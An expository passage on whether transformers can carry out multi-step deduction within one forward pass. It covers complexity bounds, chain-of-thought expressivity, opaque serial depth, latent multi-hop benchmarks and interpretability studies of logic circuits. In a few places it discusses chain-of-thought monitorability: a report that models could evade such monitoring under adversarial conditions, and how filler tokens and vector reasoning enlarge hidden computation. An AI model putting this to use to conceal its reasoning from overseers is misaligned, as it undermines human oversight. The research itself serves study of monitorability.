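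If TC⁰ and P are different classes, no fixed-depth transformer can solve Horn problems of every size in one pass. Path-finding is complete for a smaller class, NL, so the same limit applies to it if TC⁰ and NL are different. The two problems differ in how many more layers a transformer needs as the problem grows.

### Long chains need few extra layers

If the workers use the parallel method of joining neighbouring arrows, the number of rounds grows very slowly with the length of the path. Each round doubles the length of path they can cover, so a chain of k links takes about log₂ k rounds. The four links from A to E take two rounds, and a thousand links take ten.

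Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, turned this idea into a transformer that decides whether one point in a graph leads to another. For n points it needs about

$$18 + 2\log_2 n$$

layers. With 32 layers, as in some smaller language models, it can handle 128 points. With 80 layers it can handle about 2.1 billion. The number of layers isn't the only cost, though. A round of doubling has to consider every pair of points and every point that might lie between them, which is already about 2.1 million combinations for 128 points.

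Nobody knows how to make the depth grow more slowly than this. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) connects transformers to a standard model of parallel computing. In that model, every known method for such problems on sparse graphs takes about log n rounds, and researchers conjecture that no method can be faster.

The construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Researchers have seen small trained networks work through a chain layer by layer, which uses more layers than doubling would. Merrill and Sabharwal studied a related task, recognizing patterns that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can check, and found that the depth needed for successful training closely matched their theory.

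### What written steps add

Every token that a network writes before its answer brings another forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds for an input of length n:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most the problems that need memory proportional to log n, which probably excludes path-finding and Horn problems |
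| About n | Among others, every problem that needs only a fixed amount of memory |
| About n² | Path-finding as well |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P, including Horn problems |

The proof that writing out steps helps constructs a transformer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The construction assumes a slightly idealized form of attention and a small change to how the layers rescale their inputs.

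A logarithmic number of extra layers is enough for path-finding, but a logarithmic number of extra tokens probably isn't. Each layer updates the information at every position, while each token adds only one symbol, which carries at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens.

These results weaken the argument that only internals can explain an answer, because it assumes that a verbal account is merely an effect of the computation. Suppose a transformer solves every Horn problem correctly after writing out some steps. If TC⁰ and P are different, its last forward pass could not have worked out some of the answers from the rules alone. Those answers depend on something in the written tokens, so a description of the final pass that ignored the text would leave out a cause.

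Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculate this limit for real models in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is roughly the longest sequence of basic operations that a system can perform between one readable token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they found that it is at most 4,490 for the smallest version and 11,662 for the largest, at the greatest text length each one supports. Doubling the text length adds only 8 operations to the first figure and 20 to the second. A deduction that needed more successive operations than this could not fit into one pass, but for most practical problems nobody knows how many operations are unavoidable.

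### What the theorems leave open

The results about TC⁰ concern what happens as problems grow without limit, so they don't show that any particular network needs to write anything down to solve a problem with five rules, or even fifty. They also concern solving every problem exactly. A network might use a shortcut that works on nearly all the Horn problems people give it and fails only on rare ones. The separations between TC⁰ and the larger classes also remain unproved.

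The theorems also don't require the written record to be readable. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) says a transformer accepts an input if the last token after the allowed number of steps is a designated symbol. The definition sets no condition on what the earlier tokens mean. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) describes the usual proofs, in which the tokens keep track of the state and tape of a simulated machine, so they would look nothing like the four-step proof. A network could also swap the meanings of its tokens consistently, as in the Catalan example, without changing what it can compute.

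In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) count tokens as an interpretable bottleneck if the model first learned to produce them by imitating human-made material and nobody has since changed the kind of data they carry. The tokens still count even if later training has made the text illegible. Their version of the measure is therefore easy to apply before training starts, but a low score doesn't guarantee that anyone can follow the reasoning.

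OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports no evidence that the model hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text. However, OpenAI also concluded that models of Astra's class could evade its chain-of-thought monitoring under adversarial conditions.

### How many steps current models manage

Experimenters usually measure unwritten reasoning in "hops". The question "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two hops, because the model needs Tesla's age at death before it can identify the element. A model may still answer correctly from memory, without working through both hops. According to *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), memorized answers could largely, though not fully, explain models' earlier successes at such questions.

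For *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt wrote new questions that combine unrelated facts, so that models were unlikely to have memorized the answers. Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 46% of the two-hop questions and 18% of the three-hop ones without writing any reasoning. The much older GPT-4 answered 9.7% and 3.9%. Every model was at or near chance with four hops. Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's reasoning, so Greenblatt used a workaround, and there is a small chance that Gemini still did some hidden reasoning.

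Greenblatt also asked models to add up several separate facts. They did better at this than at following the same number of hops, as expected if parallel work is easier than serial work, but the difference was smaller than Greenblatt had predicted. The task is more like the running example when the prompt supplies the facts in tables. In that setting, when the prompt also repeated the material, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed two and three links perfectly and four links more than 75% of the time.

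In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon*, GPT-6 Astra answered all 1,000 questions correctly on a look-up test with up to ten hops, while the earlier GPT-5.5 scored 63%. This doesn't show that Astra performs ten look-ups in a row, because a network that joined links in pairs, doubling the hops covered each round, would need only four rounds.

Subramani's *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* uses a series of questions to show where Astra begins to fail on facts from memory. The simplest version asked Astra to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube instead of naming it, accuracy fell to 70%. It fell to 62% when the question also described the Danube as the longest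 river through Ulm, and to 20% when it also described Ulm as Einstein's birthplace. GPT-5.6 Sol got 30% on the first version and almost nothing on the others. Subramani puts Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops and Sol's at two or three, but these estimates rest on only 24 prompts, and there is some doubt about how to count the hops.

Estimates in human working time are even less certain. The study that ran the look-up test suggests that, without writing, Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take people between 8 minutes and an hour, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5. But Astra had nearly perfect scores on so many of the tests that the researchers added ten imaginary longer ones and assumed it would score zero on them. Without those, the median estimate is 7.2 hours and the range has no upper limit.

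The scores on individual tests are more informative. Astra solved only 31% of the sudoku puzzles and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are similar number grids. In both, an entry often follows only from several others together, much like the conclusion of a Horn rule. The theory roughly predicts this gap between the puzzle scores and the perfect look-up score, though the grid format may also explain some of it.

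### Meaningless filler tokens

Greenblatt also added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. With this irrelevant text, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 46% to 60% on two-hop questions and from 18% to 34% on three-hop ones. With 500 such numbers, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points from 77%. But adding ten numbers lowered its score on a numerical test of strategic scheming by about 14 points.

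Filler tokens can't store intermediate results as written steps do, because the experimenter chooses them in advance. They do give the network extra positions at which to compute in parallel. Filler lengthens the input but leaves the network's depth fixed, so the network stays within TC⁰ as long as the amount of filler grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. This makes the gain on three-hop questions a little puzzling. The extra positions may make each fact easier to retrieve, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

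The effect is fairly new in large models. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which replacing the chain of thought with filler dots did not help commercial models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) then showed that small transformers could learn to use filler, but only after training on worked examples whose steps could run in parallel. When the steps in the worked examples depended on the particular problem, filler did not improve performance on the longer problems.

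Filler tokens complicate any experiment on chains of thought. If a model does better when it writes 300 tokens of reasoning, some of the gain may come from having 300 more positions to compute in, regardless of the tokens' content.

### Loops and reasoning in vectors

The argument that long deductions have to pass through text depends on the architecture. One way to change the architecture is to loop the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says that OpenAI did this in part of Astra. A fixed number of loops only makes a transformer deeper, so the TC⁰ result still applies. Raschka likewise writes in *OpenAI Astra looped transformers* that looping adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of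 GPT-4's, according to Sheffield and colleagues.

If so, depth alone seems unlikely to explain Astra's lead in hops. Subramani guesses that looping gives the network several chances to retrieve facts stored in its early layers. An ordinary network that finds an intermediate answer late in the pass may already have passed the layers that hold the next fact.

A bigger change is to let the model reason in vectors. In a method called COCONUT, the network feeds its final vector of activations back in as the next input without converting it to a token, so the intermediate results don't have to be put into words. If nobody can read the vectors, the opaque serial depth is multiplied by the number of steps. A thousand vector steps in a model like the largest Gemma 3 would raise the upper bound on that depth from 11,662 to more than 11 million.

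Estimates of opaque depth depend heavily on whether the model's intermediate states are judged readable. Google's DiffusionGemma produces a block of text by revising the whole block in up to 48 rounds. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) finds that the model's opaque depth is about 48 times greater if the states between rounds are unreadable than if they are readable. If they are readable, its depth is only 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model.

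A model that can run a long hidden deduction may not do so. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) examined CODI, another method for reasoning in vectors, on problems with different numbers of hops. On the longer problems, the model did not reliably work through every intermediate result. It often represented only the later results and combined them with the last input when it produced the answer.

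## Small networks trained on logic problems and taken apart

The theorems in the previous section describe what a network could compute with some choice of weights, but a trained network may compute something else. The most direct way to find out what it computes is to train one on deduction problems and then work out what each part does. So far, researchers have done this most completely for very small networks that perform a single task.

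### A network that writes out its steps

Maltoni and Ferrara (2025), in *Toward Mechanistic Explanation of Deductive Reasoning in Language Models*, trained a transformer on problems like the running example. That example comes from their 2026 revision of the paper, which adds a second task. They started from a standard small design and simplified it as far as they could while the network still learned. The resulting network has two layers, with one attention head in each, and no multi-layer perceptrons. It has 144,384 weights, compared with billions in a large language model.

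The training set contained 3,072 problems, each with the written steps and the final answer, 1 or 0. It covered about one in 150 million of the possible problems. The network reached about 100% accuracy, including on 1,024 problems it had not trained on. An output counted as correct only if every character of the steps and the answer was right.

The design of the problems prevents a network from succeeding by learning which sets of rules usually go with "yes". Maltoni and Ferrara began with a chain of five rules, broke it by inserting a seventh letter, and shuffled the rules. The first letter of the original chain then no longer leads to the last, but it can lead to the inserted letter, so the same rules can appear in both a "no" problem and a "yes" problem. For example, A→F doesn't follow from the broken chain, but A→K does.

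Only about 20% of training runs succeeded within 250 passes through the data, compared with 80% for the full six-layer design. Maltoni and Ferrara examined a few of the successful networks, so they explain what a network does once it has learned the task, but little about how often training succeeds.

### Induction heads

For each position in the text, an attention head computes a query, a key and a value. The query encodes what to look for, the key encodes what a query can match, and the value is the information to copy. The head compares the query at one position with the keys at that position and earlier ones, then copies values mostly from the positions that match best.

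An induction head uses this to continue a pattern. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again later, the head makes B more likely to come next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe how two heads in different layers do this together:

1. A head in an earlier layer copies each token onto the position after it. The position of B now also holds a record that A came before.
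2. The induction head, in a later layer, uses the new A as its query. It finds the position with the matching record and copies B from it.

The second step needs the result of the first, so a one-layer network can't have induction heads. The mechanism works for any pair of tokens, even in a random sequence, because it finds the pair earlier in the text instead of relying on which pairs were common in training.

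Induction heads are named after inductive reasoning, such as concluding that B will probably follow A because it has before. When the text is a list of rules, nearly the same operation can carry out a deductive step. Given A and the rule A→B, the head retrieves B. It would do the same with two neighbouring items on a shopping list, so the step is a valid deduction only because the arrow means "implies".

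### The circuit for the running example

The network receives K→F, C→D, B→C, A→B and D→E, followed by the question A→E. It first copies the A from the question into its output. The remaining work has three stages.

The first is completing a rule. The network has written "A→" and must produce B next. In the list of rules, layer 1 copies each left-hand letter two places forward, onto the right-hand letter of the same rule, so the position of the B in A→B also carries an A. In the written steps, layer 1 copies the A one place forward, onto the arrow. Layer 2 uses this A as its query to find the rule whose right-hand position carries an A, and copies B from there.

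Once the network has written "A→B" and a comma, it has to chain to another rule. Layer 1 copies B onto the comma, and layer 2 searches for a rule with B on the left and copies B again. The search presumably also detects whether a next rule exists, since copying B again seems redundant when the comma already carries it. In the broken chain, no rule starts with K, so after writing C→K the network has to write padding instead of another step.

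The search has to ignore any B on the right of an arrow. In this rigid format, the left-hand letters always occupy the same positions, so the network can mark those positions as the ones to search. The two stages alternate until the chain ends.

The last stage produces the verdict. Layer 1 copies E from the question onto the dash before the final 1 or 0. Layer 2 then checks whether E is among the right-hand letters of the steps the network has written. E appears in D→E, so the network outputs 1. For the broken chain, F is not among B, C and K, so the network would output 0.

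In this account, the network bases its verdict on the written steps, not on a new search through the rules. Explaining the answer therefore requires the text as well as the circuit, because the network stores its intermediate results in the text. The letters also mean what a reader would expect, unlike the disguised Catalan numbers. The written steps thus appear to describe faithfully how this network reaches its answer, although they omit how it found each step.

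### How strong the evidence is

Maltoni and Ferrara found this circuit by inspection, without interventions. They looked at which positions the heads attended to, averaged the attention over many problems to find links that depend only on position, and translated activations back into letters. In two checks, 99.2% and 99.8% of the attention went to the source that their explanation predicts.

Sawant and Krejčí point out that high attention shows where information may travel, but not always what that information is or whether the answer depends on it. The translation into letters is also imperfect. When Maltoni and Ferrara looked for the question's second letter at the dash, it was only the third most likely reading. Still, a transformer can move information between positions only through attention, and this network has just one head per layer. If nearly all of a head's attention goes to one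 place, there isn't much room for information to come from elsewhere.

An experimenter could settle the matter by changing D→E to D→K in the written steps, just before the verdict, and leaving the original rules alone. A→E would still follow from the rules, but if the explanation is right, the network should output 0. If the experimenter instead changes only the original rule, the network should output 1.

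One training run gives some indirect support. After 30 passes through the data, the searches worked well only for the first steps of a chain. After 50, the network wrote every step correctly but got the verdict right only 54.7% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The attention links for the verdict had not yet formed. By about the 65th pass, training had converged.

The network at pass 50 is a real example of reasoning that doesn't produce the answer. A logical check would find no errors in its steps, yet its verdict was close to chance. Analyzing the steps alone could not distinguish it from the finished network.

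### Working backwards through a tree

In the chain task, the network never has to choose between rules, because each letter leads to at most one other. Consider instead these six rules, which form a tree with A at the root:

A→B, A→C, B→D, B→K, C→E, C→F

The task is to write the path from A to K. The first step could lead to B or C, and the rules for those two steps don't determine which is right. Working backwards is easier because the only rule that leads to K starts from B, and the only rule that leads to B starts from A.

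Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, first showed that a trained network solves such problems backwards before it writes the first step. Their network had about 1.2 million weights and six layers, each with one attention head. They trained it on 150,000 trees of 16 nodes each, labelled with numbers instead of letters. It wrote the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

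For the small tree above, the same mechanism would work like this:

1. Layer 1 copies each left-hand letter onto the right-hand letter of its rule. It also copies K, the goal, to the last position in the text.
2. Layer 2 finds the rule that ends in K and copies its left-hand letter, B, to the last position.
3. Layer 3 finds the rule that ends in B and copies A.

The network has now reached the start of the path by way of B, so B is the right first step. Brinkmann and colleagues use the name "deduction heads" for the heads that do this. They resemble induction heads but work in the opposite direction, from the second item of a pair to the first. Each layer after the first can climb one level, so a six-layer network can climb five levels.

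The written path runs from A to B to K, but the network inferred it in reverse, from K to B to A. Harman remarked that an argument may differ in structure from the reasoning behind it, and here it literally does. The path is a correct proof of A→K, but it would mislead anyone who took it to show the order in which the network worked.

### Causal tests of the tree circuit

Brinkmann and colleagues tested their explanation with a method called causal scrubbing, which replaces an activation with one from a different problem that should mean the same thing. According to their hypothesis, the layer 3 head writes the node two levels above the goal. They therefore took two trees with the same node in that place and moved the head's output from one to the other. If the hypothesis is right, the swap should do no harm, however much the trees differ elsewhere. They scored the result as

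$$\frac{L_{\text{scrubbed}}-L_{\text{random}}}{L_{\text{model}}-L_{\text{random}}}$$

where each $L$ is a loss, a measure of how bad the predictions are. A score of 1 means that the altered network does as well as the original, and 0 means that it does no better than random guessing. For paths of up to five steps, the score was close to 1.

This is much stronger evidence than attention patterns. It is also relevant to the problem raised by Davidson's climber, that a state might cause the right answer for reasons unrelated to its content. The swapped activations share the relevant content, and the network works normally with either.

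For paths longer than five steps, the network uses positions that hold nothing useful, such as commas, as extra working memory. At each of these positions, it climbs the tree from some other node, starting before the goal appears in the text. Suppose the path is A→B→C→D→E→F→G→H. The last position might hold the climb from H up to E, while a comma holds the climb from E up to B. Joining the two at E shows that B leads to H. This is a partial version of the pairwise joining that lets a network cover long chains with few layers.

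To test this, the researchers replaced the activations at the extra positions with ones from another tree. The change had no effect on paths of up to four steps, hardly any at five, and a large effect on longer paths, which fits the explanation.

They also found that the network guesses at forks, favouring a node that has rules leading out of it over a dead end. This shortcut works well on these trees because a long path uses up most of the 16 nodes, so the side branches tend to be short. Part of the 99.7% accuracy may therefore come from guessing. The overall score doesn't show this, but the causal tests did, because on long paths the heads in the last two layers no longer behaved as deduction heads.

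The explanation is narrow even for this one network. Brinkmann and colleagues analysed only problems that listed the rules from the leaves up to the root, though they had trained the network on shuffled lists. Trees are also easy to search. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) points out that general graphs can contain cycles and dead ends, so a successful method must track where it has been and sometimes turn back.

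Networks trained on related problems have learned different methods. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) found a method in which the activations for each node in a graph record which other nodes it can reach, and the network merges these records layer by layer. *Spectral Journey* (2025) found that a small network trained to find shortest paths relied on distances between its learned representations of the graph's connections.

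### The direction of the written path

Maltoni and Ferrara repeated the tree experiment and compared two orders for writing the path. A network with only two layers got 54% of the paths right when it had to write them from root to leaf, and 99.7% when it could write the same nodes from leaf to root.

When the network writes the path upwards, each step is a single lookup, like completing a rule in the chain task, and two layers are enough. When it writes downwards, the hardest decision comes first, before any written steps can help, so it has to trace the path upwards internally. Whether written steps can do part of a computation therefore depends on their order as well as their content. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) examines how shallow networks can avoid this problem by writing the path from leaf to root first and then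 reversing it.

Training on the full path doesn't tell the six-layer network how to choose the first node, so it is a little puzzling that the network learns to write downwards at all. Maltoni and Ferrara argue that the later nodes act as easier practice problems. The last node before the leaf takes only one lookup, the one before that takes two, and so on. Early in training, the network was far more accurate on nodes close to the leaf and on short paths. By the tenth pass through the data, these differences had mostly disappeared. So a written path can teach a network to reason internally, even if the network doesn't later use the text for that reasoning.

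### Networks that learned something else

When Maltoni and Ferrara trained networks on the chain task using only the verdicts, without written steps, the networks did not learn to follow chains. The full design, with six layers, eight heads per layer and multi-layer perceptrons, got the training problems almost perfectly right but did no better than guessing on new ones. When they used ten times as many examples, 150,000 in all, the network memorized those too. Maltoni and Ferrara think several layers could in principle follow the chain internally, one rule per layer, but they don't know how to get training to produce this.

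In one surprising case, a two-layer network trained on 36,864 problems from an earlier version of their dataset gave correct verdicts without writing any steps. They found no sign of induction heads inside it, and further tests showed that it was counting the different letters in each problem. In that dataset, every "yes" problem was an unbroken chain of five rules, which contains six different letters, while every "no" problem had a seventh letter that broke the chain.

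No test drawn from the same dataset could have exposed the counting, because it gave the right answer every time, but problems of another kind would. The running example and the broken chain both contain seven letters, so the counting network should answer "no" to both. Inspecting the internals showed that the network lacked the expected mechanism, which gave the researchers a reason to look for another, but they needed separate tests to identify the counting.

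The revised dataset mostly fixes this flaw. A "yes" problem whose chain uses all five rules still has six letters, while every other problem has seven. A network could use the letter count to recognize the longest chains, but the count wouldn't help it write out the steps.

The tree data had a different flaw. Maltoni and Ferrara used trees published by Brinkmann and colleagues, and at first a network seemed to solve them without writing the path. But the program that generated the trees had numbered the side branches in order, so away from the correct path, each node had a larger number than the node above it. A rule such as 9→4 therefore showed that 9 was on the path. Once Maltoni and Ferrara removed this pattern, accuracy stayed at around 50–60%.

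This flaw doesn't undermine the causal tests on short paths, which directly measured what the heads contribute. On long paths, Brinkmann and colleagues found that both the stored partial climbs and guessing influenced the answer. The numbering may have influenced it too.

### Shortcuts that come from logic itself

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* that these failures have a deeper cause than careless data. They studied BERT, an older language model that is small by current standards, on rules with one to three premises, similar to the Horn rules in the previous section. A typical rule was that if Alice is smart and cautious, she is sad. BERT had to decide whether a further statement about her followed from the given facts and rules.

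They first proved that BERT can do the task by setting the weights of a standard-size BERT by hand. This model solved every problem of up to ten steps, using each layer after the first for one step of reasoning. They then trained ordinary BERT models on problems generated in two ways. The "rules first" method picks facts and rules at random and works out what follows. The "labels first" method decides which statements will be true, then adds facts and rules to match. Either method can generate every possible problem of this kind. The table gives accuracy on problems that need six steps.

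| Training problems | Tested on rules first | Tested on labels first |
|---|---|---|
| Rules first | 95.5% | 57.3% |
| Labels first | 69.2% | 99.0% |

Whether a conclusion follows from a set of rules doesn't depend on the method used to generate them, so a model that had learned to work it out would do equally well on problems from every method. Training on both kinds of problem together raised accuracy on both, but accuracy dropped again, to 55.2%, on problems generated with a slightly altered version of the labels-first method.

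One cause was the number of rules. In the rules-first data, the statement followed in about half of the problems with 38 rules and in 93% of those with 80. Adding a rule can never stop a conclusion from following, so a longer list of rules tends to entail more. The number of rules is therefore a shortcut to the answer in almost any natural collection of problems.

Zhang and colleagues balanced the data so that, for up to 80 rules, the number of rules no longer predicted the answer. Accuracy on six-step labels-first problems rose from 57.3% to 68.1%, which suggests that BERT was also using other cues. These may include the number of facts and the average number of premises per rule, and cues can combine. Removing every such cue by balancing is impractical. For one set of values, balancing the first cue required generating at least 5.5 times as many problems, balancing two required 20 times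 as many, and balancing three required about 56 times as many.

This evidence comes entirely from inputs and outputs, so experimenters can discover that a network uses a shortcut without examining its internals. But they have to think of a test on which the shortcut fails. The BERT model trained on both kinds of problem would have passed the two obvious tests, and only a third revealed its shortcut. With a correct description of a circuit, we can predict such failures. For instance, we can tell from the description of the counting network that it will get the running example wrong.

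### Induction heads in larger models

The circuits in this section depend on conditions that large models don't share. In the chain task, each letter is a single token and always appears in one of a few fixed positions. The two-layer network also uses the same code for each letter in its input and output, which makes its activations unusually easy to translate. Maltoni and Ferrara acknowledge that their methods may not transfer to large pretrained models, and Brinkmann and colleagues leave open whether such models use similar mechanisms.

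Large models contain induction heads, which makes it plausible that they use similar components for reasoning, but it is less certain how much those heads matter. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt. They had strong causal evidence for this in small networks without multi-layer perceptrons, but their evidence for large models was mainly that the heads and the ability appeared at the same time during training.

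Later work has tested the claim by disabling heads. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes most in-context learning to a different group, function-vector heads, which tend to lie slightly deeper in the network and overlap little with induction heads. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) adds a control by comparing the damage from disabling the most induction-like heads with the damage from disabling the same number at random. Without such a comparison, researchers may not notice that a head that behaves like part of a deduction circuit contributes very little to the model's answer.

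## Interventions inside large language models solving logic problems

A language model with billions of weights is too big to read the way Maltoni and Ferrara read their two-layer network. Researchers can still intervene on it, and several groups have done so with deduction problems, mainly using activation patching and ablation.

### One clean prompt and one altered prompt

Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, use pairs of prompts like this one, where ¬ means "not":

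- Clean: A is True, B is False, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is
- Altered: A is True, B is True, C = (¬A or ¬B). C is

The clean and altered prompts differ by one word, which reverses the answer. In the clean prompt, B is false, so ¬B is true and C is true. In the altered prompt, ¬A and ¬B are both false, so C is false.

Activation patching copies part of one run into the other:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations at every layer and position. The model answers "True".
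2. Run it on the altered prompt. It answers "False".
3. Run it on the altered prompt again, but at one layer and one position, replace the activation with the one saved from the clean run. Let the rest of the model compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the answer has moved back towards "True". Then repeat the procedure for other layers and positions.

Chen and colleagues measure the answer by the difference between two probabilities:

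$$D = P(\text{True}) - P(\text{False})$$

Suppose that on the altered prompt the model gives "True" a probability of 5% and "False" 95%, so D is −0.9. If a patch changes these to 70% and 30%, D rises to 0.4, so the patch has an effect of 1.3.

Patching B's truth value before the first layer has a large effect, but only because it turns the altered prompt back into the clean one. Patching at higher layers is more informative. If patching B's position stops helping at some layer and patching the end of the expression starts to help, the information about B has moved to the end of the expression.

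Patching activations from one prompt into another can only show the effect of what differs between them. "A is True" comes before the changed word, and a transformer's activations at each token depend only on the text up to that token, so the activations for "A is True" are identical in both runs. Patching them changes nothing, even though C would be true in both prompts if A were false.

Ablation removes information instead of copying it. The researcher runs the clean prompt and replaces a component's output with an average, often taken over many prompts. This keeps what the component contributes to every prompt and removes what is specific to this one. If the model then no longer answers correctly, the component was necessary. A component can matter without being necessary if the model has another way to reach the answer. To test whether a group of components is sufficient, the researcher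 leaves that group alone and ablates the others.

### Finding the rule, then the fact

*A Implies B* (Hong, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) studied three models with public weights: Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B. A typical problem gives the rules that A or B implies C and that D implies E, and states that A and D are true and B is false. The model must determine whether C is true.

After seeing a few worked examples, the models write a short proof, beginning "A is true", and then give the value of C. The researchers examined the models just before the first letter of the proof. To choose A, a model has to find the rule about C, look up A and B, and pick the one that makes the rule apply. When a model made a mistake on an "or" problem, its first token was always wrong. Gemma-2-9B wrote correct proofs for about 83% of these problems and Mistral-7B for about 70%. Gemma-2-27B wrote correct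 proofs for 86% of the problems in a version that also included "and".

The altered prompt asks about E instead of C, so the proof should start with D. Patching in Gemma-2-9B identified 13 attention heads, which the researchers divided into four kinds. To test whether these 13 were sufficient, they ran the clean prompt but held every other head at its value from the altered prompt. On their scale, 1 means the model favors A over D by its usual margin, and −1 means it favors D over A by the same margin. With only the 13 heads running normally, the score was 0.94. The table shows the effect of also holding one kind of head at its altered value.

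| Kind of head | What it does | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | Finds the rule that ends in the queried letter | −0.97 |
| Rule-moving | Carries that information to the position where the answer begins | −0.40 |
| Fact-processing | Attends to the sentence that states the relevant fact | 0.17 |
| Decision | Attends to the letter that the model should write | −1.11 |

The descriptions in the middle column come partly from attention patterns. For example, one rule-locating head put over 85% of its attention on the conclusion of the right rule. The researchers also tested the roles causally. In one experiment, they swapped the order of the two rules, which changes where each rule is but not the answer. A head that looks up a rule by its position should go wrong if it receives its keys from the swapped prompt. Replacing the keys this way had the largest effect for the rule-locating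 heads.

The score of 0.94 shows that the 13 heads are enough to transmit the effect of the question, but it doesn't show that they can do the deduction by themselves. Both prompts contain the same rules and facts, so the heads that the researchers held fixed still carried whatever they had computed about those. The multi-layer perceptrons also kept running.

Hong and colleagues also trained three-layer transformers on the same task. These were almost perfectly accurate, but their steps were much more mixed together. A partial answer already appeared in the second layer, whereas the large models did little with the rules until they reached the question. The circuits in the previous section may therefore be a poor guide to what large models do, even on the same problems. The large models also differ by size. Gemma-2-27B has additional heads that attend to the words "and" and "or", and some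 of its fact-processing heads affect the output directly instead of going through the decision heads.

### Suppressing the repeated term

The inference that joins two arrows in the running example has a traditional form: if all A are B and all B are C, then all A are C. In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) gave models the two premises and the words "Therefore, all A are", and checked whether C was more probable than B as the next token. They worked mostly on GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 model with 345 million weights. It got this form right 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

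Their altered prompt replaced the second B with a new letter, so that the premises no longer connected. With patching and ablation, they arrived at the following mechanism:

1. Some early heads find the previous "A are" in the text and copy what came after it, which was B. This favours the wrong answer.
2. Induction heads detect that B appears in both premises.
3. Another head, working at the position of C, attends to the second B and lowers B's score.
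4. Later heads copy C to the end of the text, and C overtakes B.

Kim and colleagues describe this as error correction and say that a human expert would not reason this way. When the terms were letters, ablating the circuit lowered performance, and keeping only the circuit's heads restored it completely. The result also held when they used numbers instead of letters, or "each" instead of "all".

The mechanism seems to reach C by eliminating the term that occurs twice. If that is all it does, the model should also complete "All A are B. All C are B. Therefore, all A are" with C, which doesn't follow. (All cats are animals and all dogs are animals, but cats aren't dogs.) The researchers tested 15 forms of syllogism, all valid, so their results don't show whether the model makes this mistake. But its successes fit elimination fairly well. The circuit was necessary and sufficient for all four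 forms on which the model reached 60% accuracy, and none of the four contains "no" or "not". On one form with a negative premise, accuracy was 4%.

They then replaced the letters with words. Some syllogisms had true premises (all men are humans, all humans are mortal) and some had a false one (all pilots are people, all people are blond). The circuit was necessary for both kinds but sufficient only when the premises were true, so with false premises the model must have relied on other heads as well.

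Kim and colleagues think these other heads carry beliefs about the world that contaminate the reasoning. Their evidence comes from changing only the first term, A, which should not affect whether C beats B. The score changed by an average of 0.00 when the terms were letters and 0.66, about three times the baseline, when they were words.

This shows that particular words affect the circuit's result, but "belief" may be too strong a term for the cause. The effect varied widely between examples (standard deviation 1.27), and not all models scored higher with true premises. Llama-3.2-1B scored 81% with true premises and 70% with false ones, but Pythia-410M scored 40% with true premises and 51% with false ones. Ordinary associations between words might explain much of this.

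Kim and colleagues found a pattern compatible with the suppression mechanism in Llama-3.2-1B and the two larger Pythia models they examined. They also found a variant in two Qwen models, which suppress the repeated term at the end of the text instead of at the position of C.

### The order in which models use a problem

Chen and colleagues covered much more logic, with problems that use 11 rules, including double negation (¬¬A is equivalent to A) and De Morgan's laws, which relate "and" to "or". About half the problems take one step and the rest take two. They examined Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which had to answer "True" or "False" without writing any steps.

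They divided each prompt into the facts, the expression and the question, and ablated one part at a time at each layer. Ablating the facts did the most damage in early layers, the expression in middle layers and the question in late layers. Patching gave matching results, with the greatest effect first at the truth values in the facts, then at the last token of the expression, and finally at the end of the question.

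The prompt gave the facts first, which might have caused this sequence, so the researchers repeated the experiments with the expression before the facts. The stages kept their order but were closer together. In Qwen3-8B, the facts mattered most one or two layers later than before, and the other two parts mattered most a few layers earlier.

This is a good control, but the evidence for the middle stage in the reversed prompts comes from ablation alone. In these prompts, the expression comes before the fact that differs, so patching the expression can't have any effect. Almost any algorithm would also produce roughly the same order of stages, since a system has to pick up the truth values before it can evaluate the expression.

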